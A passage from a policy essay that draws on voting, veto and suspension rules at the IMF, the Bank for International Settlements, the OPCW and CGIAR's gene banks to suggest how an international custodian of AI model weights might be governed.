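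An increase in basic votes could end the American veto without any change in quotas. If basic votes made up about 14.5% of the total instead of 5.5%, the US share would fall just below 15%. In 2005, IMF staff listed such an increase among the ways to shift voting power, along with special increases for some members and voluntary reductions by others. But any increase in basic votes large enough to end the veto would need an amendment, which the United States could block.

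At the IMF, as at the IAEA, a member can lose assistance more easily than its vote. A simple majority can cut a member off from loans, so the 70% and 85% rows of the table matter less to a beneficiary state than they seem to. The G7 countries have about 41% of the votes, and together with Spain, the Netherlands, South Korea, Australia, Belgium, Switzerland and Sweden they have a majority. Emerging and developing countries have about 40% between them. If they vote together, they can block a suspension of voting rights but not a refusal to lend.

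The IMF has rarely used the harsher penalties. It suspended the voting rights of Sudan in 1993, Zaire in 1994 and Zimbabwe in 2003, after they fell behind on their debts or stopped cooperating over them. It has expelled only one member, Czechoslovakia, in 1954.

Some countries have lost access to IMF resources without a vote to suspend them, because the IMF would not deal with a government until enough members recognised it. In March 2020 it turned down Venezuela's request for an emergency loan of about $5 billion because members did not agree on who governed the country. In August 2021, after the Taliban took Kabul, it blocked Afghanistan's access to its SDRs for a similar reason. The IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025) still listed Afghanistan, Myanmar and Venezuela as unable to consent to their own quota increases. A custodian's statute should specify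 who represents a member after a coup or a disputed election, and whether a hosted model keeps running in the meantime. Otherwise, a hospital could lose a model it relies on because of a dispute over who governs its country.

### Directors who vote for many countries

The IMF has 191 members and 25 directors, so most members share a director. The largest shareholders, including the United States, Japan, China and Germany, each elect their own. The other members form groups called constituencies. Each constituency elects one director, who must cast all its votes as a block even when its members disagree.

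Inside a constituency, a large member can have all the power. Canada shares a director with Ireland and ten Caribbean countries and has about two-thirds of the group's votes, so it can choose the director alone. Jamaica's votes count towards the group's total, but on the Penrose-Banzhaf index Jamaica has no power within the group. Groups with more equal members often rotate the post.

Until November 2024, two directors represented the more than forty IMF members in sub-Saharan Africa. The IMF then added a twenty-fifth seat to its Executive Board, and the region now elects three directors. The new seat did not add to the region's votes, which remain below 5% of the total.

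The extra seat still helps because the Executive Board seldom takes a formal vote. Its chair, the Managing Director, judges from the discussion whether a proposal has enough support, so an additional director can argue a case, question the staff and look for allies. Each African director also represents fewer countries, about fifteen on average instead of more than twenty. The 2008 reform had taken a smaller step to ease the workload by letting directors who represent many countries appoint a second deputy.

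The seat was probably easy to agree on because it took no votes from any large shareholder. A beneficiary state should accept a similar seat from a custodian but should not give up votes in exchange.

### Two reforms that waited for Congress

In December 2010 the Board of Governors agreed to double quotas and move more than six percentage points of quota share to emerging economies and other under-represented members. China would rise from sixth place to third. The package also ended the right of the five largest members to appoint their directors, so every director would have to win an election.

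The package would preserve the American veto and hardly change the US share of votes. Congress still took more than five years to approve it, according to Devex's *3 things to know about IMF quota reform*. The reform of the Executive Board took effect on 26 January 2016. The American law authorising a US quota increase of about SDR 40.9 billion let the US governor consent only as far as Congress had already appropriated the money, according to the text in PolicyRisk's *§286xx Quota Increase*. In practice, the US veto therefore belongs partly to Congress, which does not attend the meetings.

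The same thing is happening again, over a reform that does not change voting shares. In December 2023 the governors concluded the 16th review of quotas by raising every member's quota by 50%. The IMF planned to reduce its borrowing from members at the same time, so the change would mainly replace temporary credit with permanent money. The Bretton Woods Committee's *Understanding IMF Quota Reform* notes that the increase preserves the distribution of voting shares, and so the American veto.

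The increase takes effect only when members with 85% of quotas have consented. By 29 October 2025, 132 members with 72.78% of quotas had consented, according to the IMF's 2025 paper. The United States, with about 17.4%, had not. Even if every other member had consented, the total would have reached only about 82.6%.

In April 2026 the IMF's Managing Director, Kristalina Georgieva, was optimistic that Congress would approve the increase that year, Lawder and Shalal reported for Reuters. A month later the Executive Board extended the deadline by another six months, to 15 November 2026, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026). The IMF is not short of money in the meantime because members have kept most of their loans to it in place. This makes the delay easier to tolerate and may also prolong it.

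A change in vote shares is further off. When the governors concluded the 16th review, they also asked for possible approaches, due by June 2025, to realigning quotas. The deadline slipped to spring 2026, and the task shrank to drafting a "set of principles to guide future discussions", as the Bretton Woods Project (2025), a group that monitors the IMF and the World Bank, pointed out.

The IMF (2026) published the Diriyah Guiding Principles in time for the second deadline. Under the principles, quota shares should better reflect members' positions in the world economy and protect the poorest members, but no single review should change any member's share excessively. The members have agreed to work on a new formula but have not said what it should contain. The principles also treat the 2025 Executive Board as the baseline for any later change, which should protect Africa's third seat and may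 also protect the seats of European countries whose share of the world economy is shrinking.

The International Monetary and Financial Committee (IMFC), a group of ministers and central bankers that advises the IMF, endorsed the principles in its April 2026 *Chair's Statement*. In the same statement, the members looked forward to completing the 16th review "with no further delay". The Bretton Woods Project (2026) noted that the United States, which has a seat on the committee, had not ratified the increase.

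In late 2026 the distribution of votes is still essentially the one members agreed in 2010. The next chance to change it is the 17th quota review, which Nordquist and Christoph (2024), in *Governance Reforms of the Bretton Woods Institutions*, expect to conclude in 2028. They think members will see the review as illegitimate if it leaves the formula and the vote shares unchanged, but they also describe the United States and Japan as reluctant to give China a much larger role. Brazil asked for "concrete progress" in October 2025, but the countries with the most power do not want to give any of it up, according to *Para FMI, Brasil e Índia não precisam de empréstimos* (2026).

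One large state can hold up a reform at the IMF, whereas dozens more states must accept the IAEA's 1999 amendment before it takes effect. A beneficiary state that accepts a poor share of the votes at the start, on the promise of a review, is likely to keep that share for a long time.

### Influence beyond the votes

Dennis Leech (2002), in *Voting Power in the Governance of the International Monetary Fund*, computed power indices from members' 1999 vote shares and found that the United States' voting power over ordinary decisions was considerably greater than its 17% share of the votes. On decisions that needed a special majority, it had little power beyond its veto, because the high threshold made it hard for any member to get a proposal through.

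A rough calculation with today's shares gives similar results. If all 191 members vote independently and a simple majority decides, the United States is decisive in about 76% of the possible combinations of votes and Japan in about 17%. On the Penrose-Banzhaf index, the United States has about a quarter of the power with a sixth of the votes. If the G7 countries vote as one and the other members vote independently, the others' votes nearly always cancel out enough for the G7 to win. Voting as one is closer to how the G7 behaves on many questions, though its members do disagree.

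Neither calculation measures pressure that never reaches a vote. Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and James Vreeland looked for it by studying the ten temporary members of the UN Security Council. These countries serve for two years, and some regions fill their seats largely by rotation, so the timing of a country's term should have little to do with its need for a loan. During that term, its vote on the Council is useful to the IMF's largest shareholders. If temporary members get better treatment from the IMF than similar countries outside the Council, politics is a likely reason.

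Their *Global Horse Trading* (2009), which used data on 191 countries from 1951 to 2004, found that temporary members of the UN Security Council were more likely to take part in IMF programmes, even after accounting for economic and political differences between countries. Their *Politics and IMF Conditionality* (2015) covered up to 314 loan arrangements with 101 countries between 1992 and 2008, and found that Security Council members had about 30% fewer loan conditions than other borrowers.

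That is a large effect, and the method is better than asking whether America's friends get more loans. But a count of conditions does not measure how demanding each one is, and the data cannot show who asked for leniency, or whether anyone did. IMF staff might go easy on a prominent country without a request from Washington.

Randall Stone's work is closer to a custodian's problem, because he studied what happens when a borrower breaks the rules. In *The Political Economy of IMF Lending in Africa* (2004), he used monthly data from the 1990s to see how long the IMF suspended loans to African countries that missed their targets. He measured the influence of each country's patrons partly by American aid and ties to former colonial powers. The IMF resumed lending sooner to countries with influential patrons, even though all the countries were subject to the same board and voting rules.

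Stone's *Controlling Institutions* (2011) explains this with two sets of rules. In ordinary times, the members follow the formal rules and the staff have a good deal of freedom. When the United States cares strongly about a case, it bypasses the formal process, mainly through its access to the IMF's management and staff. The other members accept this, so long as it does not happen too often, because they would rather have the United States inside the IMF than outside.

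The US Treasury applies some of its pressure on the IMF in public. In April 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent again told the IMF and the World Bank to drop their climate work, and said that both were moving closer to the American position (Fitzgerald 2026, *US Treasury's Bessent repeats calls for IMF and World Bank to drop climate plans*). In the same week he complained about the IMF's gloomy forecast for the world economy, so the IMF evidently does not simply publish what its largest shareholder wants.

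Politics may matter less than these studies suggest. Sturm, who worked on both Security Council papers, had earlier tested many of the proposed explanations with Helge Berger and Jakob de Haan in *Which Variables Explain Decisions on IMF Credit?* (2005). Using data on 118 countries from 1971 to 2000, they checked whether each variable still mattered when they changed the other variables in the model. The variables that passed were mostly economic, and most of the political ones failed. The study did not use the Security Council comparison, so it does not refute the later results, but it suggests that a country's finances explain most decisions to lend and that political favours change some borderline cases.

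A beneficiary state would still worry about marginal cases, since its own suspension might be one of them. More votes would not fully protect it from a state that pressures the custodian's staff. Published criteria, a written record of contacts between governments and staff, and a fixed timetable for decisions would make such pressure harder to apply and easier to notice.

### Would the creditors pay without the votes?

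The usual defence of weighted voting is that somebody has to supply the money. A member's IMF quota determines how much it must pay in and most of its votes, and guides how much it can borrow. If borrowers had a majority, they could vote themselves easy terms, and the creditors could respond by refusing the next quota increase. The borrowers would then control an institution with too little to lend. The 16th quota review gives this argument some support, because Congress has been slow to provide money even though the United States has kept its veto.

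The IMF's accounts show that creditors are willing to contribute much more than their votes reflect. Besides quotas, the IMF relies on the New Arrangements to Borrow, a set of credit lines from 40 members and institutions. Japan provides 18.39% of these credit lines and has 6.47% of quotas, while China provides 8.70% and has 6.40%. This lending earns them no extra votes on the Executive Board.

The lenders keep control over the credit lines. The IMF cannot activate them unless participants with 85% of the total agree. So creditors seem willing to lend without getting more votes on everything, provided they have a say over the use of their money.

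A producer state could likewise ask a custodian for the right to consent to the first release of its own models, in return for accepting an ordinary share of the votes on everything else. Its claim would be weaker than a creditor's because it keeps the original weights and can still use and sell the model. But its claim would also be stronger in one respect, because a borrower can repay a loan, while nobody can be sure of recovering every copy of a leaked file. A beneficiary state could accept this arrangement if the producer could not withdraw its consent after giving it.

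## The Bank for International Settlements: founders' permanent seats

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), in Basel, is a bank for central banks, which deposit part of their foreign currency and gold reserves there. Six central banks, five of them European, have had a right to sit on its board since it opened in 1930. Most of its customers have neither a seat nor a vote, but they still deposit money there. Producer states might hope that beneficiary states would trust a custodian on similar terms. But BIS customers can normally withdraw their money, whereas a custodian's users would have no deposit to withdraw.

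### A board that elects most of its own members

The six owe their seats to a long-settled dispute over the reparations Germany owed after the First World War. Governments set up the BIS partly to handle those payments, and the central banks of the countries involved became its founders. Japan's was among them, but Japan gave up its rights after the Second World War. Belgium still has a permanent seat, while China gets a seat only if the other directors vote for it. If a custodian's statutes named today's producer states, the list would probably look dated much sooner than the BIS's did.

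Article 27 of the Statutes, reprinted in the BIS's *Basic Texts* (2019), allows up to 18 directors. Six sit ex officio as governors of their central banks. They may jointly appoint one more director, who must be a national of one of their banks' countries. The board elects up to eleven others from the governors of the remaining member banks, for renewable three-year terms. The board currently has no vacancies, according to the BIS's list of directors.

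| How the director gets the seat | Seats | Who has them now |
|---|---|---|
| Ex officio | 6 | Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, United Kingdom, United States |
| Joint appointment by those six | 1 | The president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York |
| Election by the board | 11 | Brazil, Canada, China, the euro area, India, Japan, Mexico, Saudi Arabia, South Korea, Sweden, Switzerland |

Europe has eight of the 18 seats and the United States has two, which together make a majority. Five directors come from the euro area, although it has a single monetary policy. No African governor sits on the board.

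Most decisions need a simple majority of the directors present or voting by proxy, and the chair breaks ties. Since 1946, every chair has been European except Guillermo Ortiz of Mexico, who held the post from March to December 2009.

Electing a director requires the votes of two-thirds of the whole board, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against. When all 18 seats are filled, a candidate needs 12 votes. The eleven elected directors are one vote short of that, and the six founders and their joint appointee have exactly the seven votes needed to block. When one elected seat is empty, the threshold is still 12, so the ten remaining elected directors need two votes from the founders' side. A government that wants a seat therefore has to be acceptable to at least some of the founders.

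The founders have a further protection when the board issues shares or proposes a change to the Statutes. These decisions need two-thirds of the board and also a majority (four) of the six ex officio directors. The four from the euro area can supply that majority alone, and the United States cannot block it alone. If all 18 directors vote independently, each ex officio director has about 7.3% of the voting power on the Penrose-Banzhaf index and each of the others about 4.7%, so the six together have 44% of the power with a third of the seats.

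### Votes that follow the shares

The member central banks also meet as shareholders at least once a year. At these general meetings, a central bank's votes depend on how many shares investors originally bought in its country, regardless of who owns them now. For decades, private investors owned some of the shares but could not vote. Just before the BIS bought out the private investors in 2001, central banks held a little over 86% of the shares and all of the votes, according to Swissinfo's *BIS proposes share buy-back programme*.

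As at the IMF, members have unequal votes, but at the BIS those votes matter much less. The general meeting approves the accounts, the dividend and the directors' fees, and chooses the auditor, but it doesn't elect any directors. It must also approve changes to the Statutes and the capital, but only the board can propose them.

The founders are entitled to at least 55% of any new shares, in equal parts. The BIS may still issue 200,000 shares. If the founders took their minimum, they would get 110,000, or about 18,300 each, and the other members would divide the remaining 90,000. A beneficiary state should look for a clause like this in a custodian's statutes, because it can preserve the founders' position through every later expansion.

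### The founders give up their majority

The United States left its seat empty for more than sixty years, until the chairman of the Federal Reserve took it up on 13 September 1994 (Siegman, 1994, *The Bank for International Settlements and the Federal Reserve*). The governors of the Japanese and Canadian central banks were elected to the board the same year. A custodian could also keep a place for a producer state that stays out at first, but a similar delay would leave it without that state's weights for decades.

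In 2006 the board added the European Central Bank, China and Mexico. Investment Executive's *BIS elects three new board members* reported that the BIS had grown from 36 member banks to 55 over the previous ten years. *European, Chinese and Mexican central banks join BIS board* recounts that the board said then that it planned to rotate the extra seats among central banks outside the G10, a group of rich countries. Twenty years later China and Mexico both have seats. When the governors of India, Brazil and Switzerland left office in 2024, the board elected their successors by about ten days into the new year. But elected seats do sometimes move. The Dutch governor left in June 2025, and the Saudi governor joined that November.

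A larger change took effect in 2019. Until then, each of the six founders could appoint a second director of its own nationality. The reform replaced those six seats with the single joint appointment and raised the number of elected seats from nine to eleven. The table assumes that all six founders appointed a second director in the earlier years, and that two-thirds meant the same then as now.

| Board | Founders' directors | Elected | Total | What the founders could do by voting together |
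|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 12 | 5 | 17 | Pass anything |
| July 2006 | 12 | 8 | 20 | Pass ordinary decisions; block two-thirds decisions |
| Since 2019 | 7 | 11 | 18 | Block two-thirds decisions |

So widening the board shifted some control as well as adding members. Central Banking's *BIS rewrites statutes to boost board diversity* judged that the reform reduced the European directors' influence, and on ordinary business it clearly did. The founders kept their control over the shares and the Statutes. Other large or rich economies gained influence, but small central banks that only deposit money at the BIS gained none.

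The reform was quick compared with those at the IAEA and the IMF. Shareholders approved it in November 2016, and Switzerland, as host, confirmed in May 2017 that the reform could go ahead. Only six governments had to consent: Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, the United Kingdom and Switzerland (BIS, 2017). As when the IAEA made room for China, the insiders acted quickly once they wanted change, but nobody outside the group could have forced them to act.

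### Why central banks deposit money without a vote

The BIS has about 200 customers but only 63 members, according to its *Annual Report 2025/26* (2026), so roughly two-thirds of its customers have no vote even at the general meeting. Only three members, the central banks of Algeria, Morocco and South Africa, are African. On 31 March 2026 deposits stood at SDR 428 billion, including SDR 48 billion in gold. The Asia-Pacific region supplied 60% of the currency deposits and has four directors, while Europe supplied 8% and has eight directors.

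The BIS publishes deposits by region, not by depositor, so these figures don't show how much of the money comes from customers without a vote. Some of the largest deposits may belong to central banks with seats, such as China's or Japan's. Still, well over a hundred customers use the bank without a vote, and they could put their reserves into government bonds instead.

Legal immunity is one attraction of depositing money with the BIS, particularly for a government whose foreign creditors might try to seize its assets. The BIS's founding charter protects deposits from seizure, confiscation and similar measures "in time of peace and in time of war". Under the bank's Statutes, nobody may freeze or seize a deposit through the courts unless the BIS agrees.

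Depositors can also get their money back quickly. Sight and notice accounts typically need three days' notice or less, according to the BIS's *Annual Report* for 2024/25. The BIS also makes a market in its longer deposits, which run for up to five years, so customers can sell them back early. Confidentiality may help too, since a central bank selling reserves to defend its currency would rather the market didn't know, but there is less evidence for this explanation than for the others.

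Depositors' right to withdraw their money is probably their most effective substitute for a vote. Deposits fund almost nine-tenths of the BIS's balance sheet, and the bank made a profit of about SDR 1 billion in 2025/26. If it treated depositors badly, they could shrink it within days without the board's approval. Management therefore has to consider their interests even though it could outvote them.

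Central banks without a seat also have one veto. Before the BIS carries out an operation in a country's currency or market, Article 19 requires the board to let that country's central bank object, and an objection stops the operation. But a central bank that has let funds into its market generally cannot use this article to stop them leaving. A producer state's consent to the first release of its model could work the same way.

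### Russia loses access in 2022

On 10 March 2022, two weeks after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the BIS suspended the Russian central bank from all its services, meetings and other activities (Euronews, *BIS suspends Russia central bank from all services*, 2022). A spokeswoman said that the BIS was following international sanctions "as applicable" and would not help anyone get round them (Al Arabiya, *Bank for International Settlements suspends Bank of Russia*, 2022). Ukraine's central bank, which isn't a BIS member, had asked for the suspension (National Bank of Ukraine, *Bank for International Settlements Suspends russian central bank's Access to BIS Services*). The sanctions probably mattered more than the request, since the countries that imposed them supply most of the board's members.

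None of the BIS's usual attractions protected Russia. The immunities stop courts and governments from seizing a deposit, but they don't oblige the BIS to keep serving a customer. Confidentiality didn't help because the BIS itself ran the accounts. Two weeks was in principle long enough to empty an account that required three days' notice, but sanctions had already closed most of the places where Russia could have received dollars or euros.

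Russia's shares did not help either, because the general meeting has no say over who may use the bank. In 2026 the BIS still listed Russia's central bank as a member. The Statutes set no threshold or time limit for suspending a customer and require no hearing. Before the announcement of the suspension, economists were unsure whether the sanctions applied to accounts at the BIS, according to RegTech Africa's *Russia suspended from Bank for International Settlements*.

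The Statutes provide for an arbitral tribunal that can settle disputes between the BIS and a central bank over the Statutes' meaning. Its president can order temporary measures to protect either side's rights. A beneficiary state should ask for a similar tribunal at a custodian, with the power to keep a hosted model running until the tribunal has ruled.

The suspension did not drive depositors away permanently. Currency deposits reached a record SDR 399 billion at the end of 2025. Most central banks may have concluded that they would never be in Russia's position. They may also have seen that the alternatives were no safer, because the same sanctions froze the reserves Russia held directly in Western countries.

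### The BIS leaves mBridge in 2024

The dispute over mBridge was about a service, and no deposits were at stake. mBridge is a platform that lets central banks settle cross-border payments in their own digital currencies, without using the dollar. The BIS developed it with the central banks of China, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates, and with Hong Kong's monetary authority. Saudi Arabia's central bank joined later.

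In October 2024 Agustín Carstens, then the BIS's general manager, announced that the BIS was leaving the project. He said that after four years the partners could run it themselves, and denied that politics had anything to do with the decision. About a week earlier, Russia had hosted a summit of the BRICS countries, a group that includes China, and used it to promote payment systems beyond the reach of Western sanctions. Because of the timing, critics suspected that the BIS had left under American pressure, or for fear of helping Russia evade sanctions.

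The BIS's account is plausible but may be incomplete. One stated aim of its technology arm is to hand projects over to central banks, and the Dutch central bank now runs another former BIS project, a data platform on crypto markets. But the BIS has kept working on Agorá, a cross-border payments project with seven central banks and more than 40 financial institutions. It may have given up mBridge both because the project was ready to hand over and because it had become an embarrassment.

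China had a seat on the board throughout, and either could not keep the BIS in the project or did not try. Having the technology protected the partners, because they could carry on without the BIS. A state with a copy of a model's weights and the machines to run them could similarly carry on if a custodian cut it off.

### What could a beneficiary state withdraw?

The depositors at a custodian would be the producer states. If they had the same rights as a BIS depositor, any of them could withdraw its models at three days' notice, and every beneficiary state would lose them at once. A custodian's statutes should therefore make deposits irrevocable, even though some producers would then be less willing to deposit.

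A beneficiary state that left would take nothing with it. The others might even welcome its departure, since it would free computing power for them. Such states could gain some leverage by jointly paying a large share of the custodian's costs, or by hosting its data centres. Neither would give a poor state much leverage on its own, and a host could still be left with data centres but no model to run in them.

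A copy of the weights is the closest equivalent to a deposit that a beneficiary state could withdraw. Producers would resist handing over their newest models, but they might accept a right for states to take an older one, such as a model two years behind the frontier that the board had already cleared for release. A state facing suspension could then keep its tax office and hospitals running on the older model, provided it had the hardware and had tested the switch beforehand. The older model would perform worse, but the board could no longer shut those services down by ending access.

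## One state, one vote: the chemical weapons body and the seed collections held in trust

The UN General Assembly and most UN agencies give every member state one vote, and beneficiary states would probably ask a custodian to do the same. The usual justification is sovereign equality, the principle in the UN Charter that states are equal in law whatever their size. Equal votes would also protect beneficiary states in practice, because they would far outnumber producer states. A few producers could not cut anyone off without the support of many governments that might be cut off next.

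One objection is that equal votes ignore what a member contributes and how many people it represents. In a 2018 vote on chemical weapons, Monaco and India each had one vote. A producer state might well hesitate to deposit its best model with a body where it could lose a vote 190 to three. Another objection is that larger states can influence how small ones vote. A government with little at stake in a question may trade its vote for a loan, or give in to a threat that a larger country would ignore.

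Equal votes also give each small state less power than they appear to. If 193 members vote independently and a simple majority decides, each member's vote changes the outcome in about 6% of the possible combinations of the other members' votes, compared with 76% for the United States at the IMF. Small states therefore benefit from equal votes mainly when many of them vote the same way.

### How the OPCW counts votes

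The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, has checked since 1997 that its members destroy their chemical weapons and make no new ones. Its members do not depend on it for any material, so it is a poor model for a custodian's release decisions. But it has suspended a member's rights and later restored them, and both decisions are well documented.

Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention gives each of the 193 members one vote in the Conference of the States Parties, which meets every year. On matters of substance, the members first seek consensus. If they fail, the chair delays the vote for 24 hours and tries again. If that also fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide.

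An Executive Council of 41 members supervises the organisation's work between sessions. The Conference elects them by region for two-year terms, and some seats go "as a rule" to the countries with the most significant chemical industries.

| Region | Seats | Of which for the largest chemical industries |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 9 | 3 |
| Asia | 9 | 4 |
| Eastern Europe | 5 | 1 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 7 | 3 |
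| Western Europe and other states | 10 | 5 |
| Asia and Latin America, in turn | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 41 | 16 |

The 16 industry seats are similar to the IAEA's designated seats but less secure. Each regional group picks its own nominees and may consider regional factors other than industry. The whole membership then votes, whereas at the IAEA the outgoing Board chooses the designated members. A state with a large chemical industry therefore has a good claim to a seat but no guarantee of one.

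The Council needs two-thirds of all its members, or 28 votes, to decide a matter of substance. An abstention therefore has the same effect as a vote against, and 14 members can block a decision. The Conference does not count abstentions.

If one member demands a surprise inspection of another, the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Council votes to stop it, according to the OPCW's *Executive Council*. The suspected state therefore needs 31 votes to keep the inspectors out, whereas 14 are enough to block an ordinary decision.

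The Convention allows the members to suspend a state's rights but not to expel it. The Council must first ask the state to correct the problem by a deadline. If the state fails, the Council can recommend action to the Conference, which then votes.

### Two votes that went against Syria

Until November 2017 a joint team from the UN and the OPCW investigated who was behind chemical attacks in Syria's civil war. Its mandate ended after Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed an extension in the UN Security Council. OPCW inspectors could still establish that somebody had used chemical weapons, but they had no mandate to say who.

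Eleven members, including the United Kingdom, the United States, France and Japan, then called a special session of the Conference, where Russia had one vote and no veto. Britain submitted a draft asking the OPCW's own staff to identify the attackers in Syria. The OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Special Session* (2018) records that members rejected five amendments, none of which won more than 23 votes, before adopting the draft by 82 votes to 24. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict, also counts 26 abstentions.

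Russia's delegate declared his country's "categorical disagreement" and objected to what he called the politicisation of the organisation (Kalamanov, 2018, *Statement by Mr G.V. Kalamanov*). India voted against all five amendments and then against the British draft, so the members did not simply divide into a Western and a Russian bloc.

In April 2020 the new investigators reported reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had used sarin, a nerve agent, twice and chlorine once around the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. In July 2020 the Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and facilities behind those attacks, declare any other chemical weapons it still had, and correct its original declaration, but Syria did none of this.

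On 21 April 2021 the Conference suspended Syria's rights to vote, stand for the Council and hold office (OPCW, *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons*, 2021). It had never done this to a member before. The vote was 87 to 15 with 34 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations* and the German broadcaster DW.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | Yes votes as a share of votes cast | Yes votes as a share if abstentions count |
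|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018: identify the attackers | 82 | 24 | 26 | 77% | 62% |
| April 2021: suspend Syria's rights | 87 | 15 | 34 | 85% | 64% |

Both decisions would have failed if the two-thirds rule had counted abstentions as votes cast. When 87 members voted in favour, Syria needed 44 votes against to block the decision and got 15. The other 29 could have come from the 34 states that abstained, many of which were probably unwilling either to condemn Syria or to defend it.

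A custodian could better protect its members from suspension by requiring the votes of two-thirds of the whole membership. At the OPCW that would be 129 votes, far more than either proposal received. But that rule would have let a government keep its full rights after investigators concluded that it had used sarin. Beneficiary states would have to decide whether they want to give one another that much protection.

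The staged process helped Syria more than the voting threshold did. Syria knew the charge, had a deadline and had more than nine months between the Council's demand and the Conference's vote, while foreign users of Fable 5 had no warning.

Syria also lost much less than a suspended state would lose at a custodian. It remained a member and could still attend meetings and submit documents (Abdulghany, 2026, *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*). Governments might be slower to vote for a suspension that switched off another country's hospital records, so a custodian's members may not agree to one as easily as OPCW members did.

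### How Syria got its vote back

The 2021 decision allowed Syria to return only after the Director-General reported that the country had completed all the measures the Council had asked for. The members later set this condition aside.

President Bashar al-Assad fell from power in December 2024, and the new government opened Syria's sites and records to inspectors. In June 2026 it added materials, munitions and facilities to Syria's declaration that Assad's officials had left out. But 19 of the 26 issues that the OPCW's staff had raised were still open at the end of that month, according to Abdulghany.

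The Conference had already created a way around the condition in November 2025, when it adopted the OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025). Abdulghany describes this decision as letting the Council restore Syria's rights in view of its progress. The Council did so by consensus on 9 July 2026. Qatar proposed the text and 66 other members co-sponsored it, according to *OPCW Executive Council Adopts Draft Decision by Qatar to Reinstate Syria's Rights* (2026), from Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. A day earlier, the United States had announced that it would remove Syria from its list of state sponsors of terrorism, according to the Associated Press's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026).

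This decision was sensible because the new government had not carried out the attacks and was helping to find what remained of the weapons. But it depended on goodwill, and a new government with fewer allies might have waited years for inspectors to close the last issue. At a custodian, the same delay would leave a population without a service because of what its former rulers did. The statute could avoid this by restoring hosted access in steps as the state meets each condition.

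### Russia loses its seat

Russia sat on the Executive Council from the OPCW's beginning until 2024. In November 2023, Russia, Ukraine, Poland and Lithuania competed for three Eastern European seats, and Russia came last, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Fails To Win Seat on Chemical Watchdog Board* (2023). Russia has run every year since and lost each time.

| Election | Winners | Russia's votes |
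|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Lithuania, Poland, Ukraine | 65 |
| November 2024 | Czechia, North Macedonia | Not reported |
| November 2025 | Slovakia, Slovenia, Ukraine | 51 |
| November 2026 | Estonia, Poland | 46 |

The vote totals come from *Russia remains without seat in OPCW Executive Council after losing vote* (2026), by TASS, Russia's state news agency. In 2023 Russia was one vote short of the required minimum. Interfax-Ukraine's *Russia fails for fourth consecutive time to secure seat* gives the same totals for 2026. TASS's *Russia fails to get seat at OPCW Executive Council* lists the 2024 winners, and Krychkovska's *Ukraine elected to Executive Council of Organisation for Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* (2025) lists the 2025 winners.

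Russia claims the region's one industry seat. Its deputy industry minister told the Conference that Russia has almost 37% of the Eastern European facilities subject to OPCW inspection, according to TASS. If that is right, the Convention's wording supports Russia's claim, but "as a rule" allows exceptions, and the members have now made the exception four times. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, argues that a country that uses banned chemicals as weapons cannot oversee the ban.

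After Russia lost the 2023 vote, its foreign ministry also accused Western countries of "unprecedented political pressure, financial and economic blackmail", China Daily reported. Opponents of equal votes would expect this charge, and it is hard to test. Large states, including Russia, do lobby for votes in such elections. But Russia had invaded one of the other candidates, which is probably enough to explain many of the votes it lost.

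In 2026 Russia's envoy, Vladimir Tarabrin, complained more specifically that an "unfair voting formula" had forced Russia and its supporters to vote for their direct rivals, according to TASS's *OPCW Executive Council now one-third controlled by allied bloc* (2026). Presumably each ballot had to name as many candidates as there were seats. The three vote totals for 2026 (117, 111 and 46) add to 274, which would fit 137 ballots with two names each.

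Tarabrin also said that countries with shared military and political commitments would now hold more than a third of the Council. That matters because 14 of the 41 members can block any decision of substance. Estonia, Poland, Slovakia and Slovenia, all NATO members, now hold four of Eastern Europe's five seats. If NATO members also filled all ten Western seats, the alliance would have exactly 14 seats, or 13 if Russia replaced one of those four countries.

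Another Russian diplomat, Azar Dzhioev, warned that any member can now demand a vote against a regional group's nominee it dislikes, according to TASS's *EU, NATO members interfering in OPCW Executive Council elections* (2026). Smaller states might share this worry, because a region cannot be sure of sending the representative it wants when the whole membership decides every seat. An unpopular beneficiary state could lose its seat on a custodian's board the same way Russia did, and it would have far less influence than Russia.

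Unseating a producer would also be riskier for a custodian than unseating Russia was for the OPCW. The OPCW needs Russia to admit inspectors, and Russia has stayed a member. A custodian would need its producers to keep depositing new models, and a producer that had just lost its seat could stop doing so.

### The power of the largest payer

The OPCW still depends on its richest member for money, even though all members have equal votes. Members share the costs roughly as they share the UN's, so the United States owes the most. By October 2026 it had paid only 20% of its €17 million contribution for the year, an expert told Reuters, as reported in The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026). The unpaid €13.6 million or so is roughly two-thirds of the €20 million the OPCW was short in November. That shortfall is about a quarter of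 its budget, according to TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026).

The Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told her staff to pause operations in December, possibly including the work in Syria. The members had voted for that work and the Syrian government wanted it, but the organisation was still short of money.

These reports contain no evidence that the United States withheld the money to change a particular decision. It could do so, however, and a member loses its vote only when it owes as much as its contributions for the previous two full years. A custodian would have large monthly bills for computing power, so the same rule would give its biggest payer considerable influence. A reserve covering a year or two of running costs would help, though the OPCW has already spent its reserve of €8 million.

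### Who owned the seeds?

Model weights more closely resemble the crop seed collections of CGIAR, a network of agricultural research centres funded by governments, foundations and the World Bank. The centres' gene banks, which are cold stores for seeds and other plant material, can send a breeder a small sample and keep the rest. The breeder can then multiply the sample without limit, and the gene bank cannot reliably get it back, as is also the case with a file of weights.

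By 1994 the centres had about half a million samples of rice, wheat, maize, beans and other crops, many of them from farmers' fields in developing countries. Nobody had settled who owned them. The Convention on Biological Diversity, in force since December 1993, recognised each state's rights over its own genetic resources but left open what should happen to existing collections.

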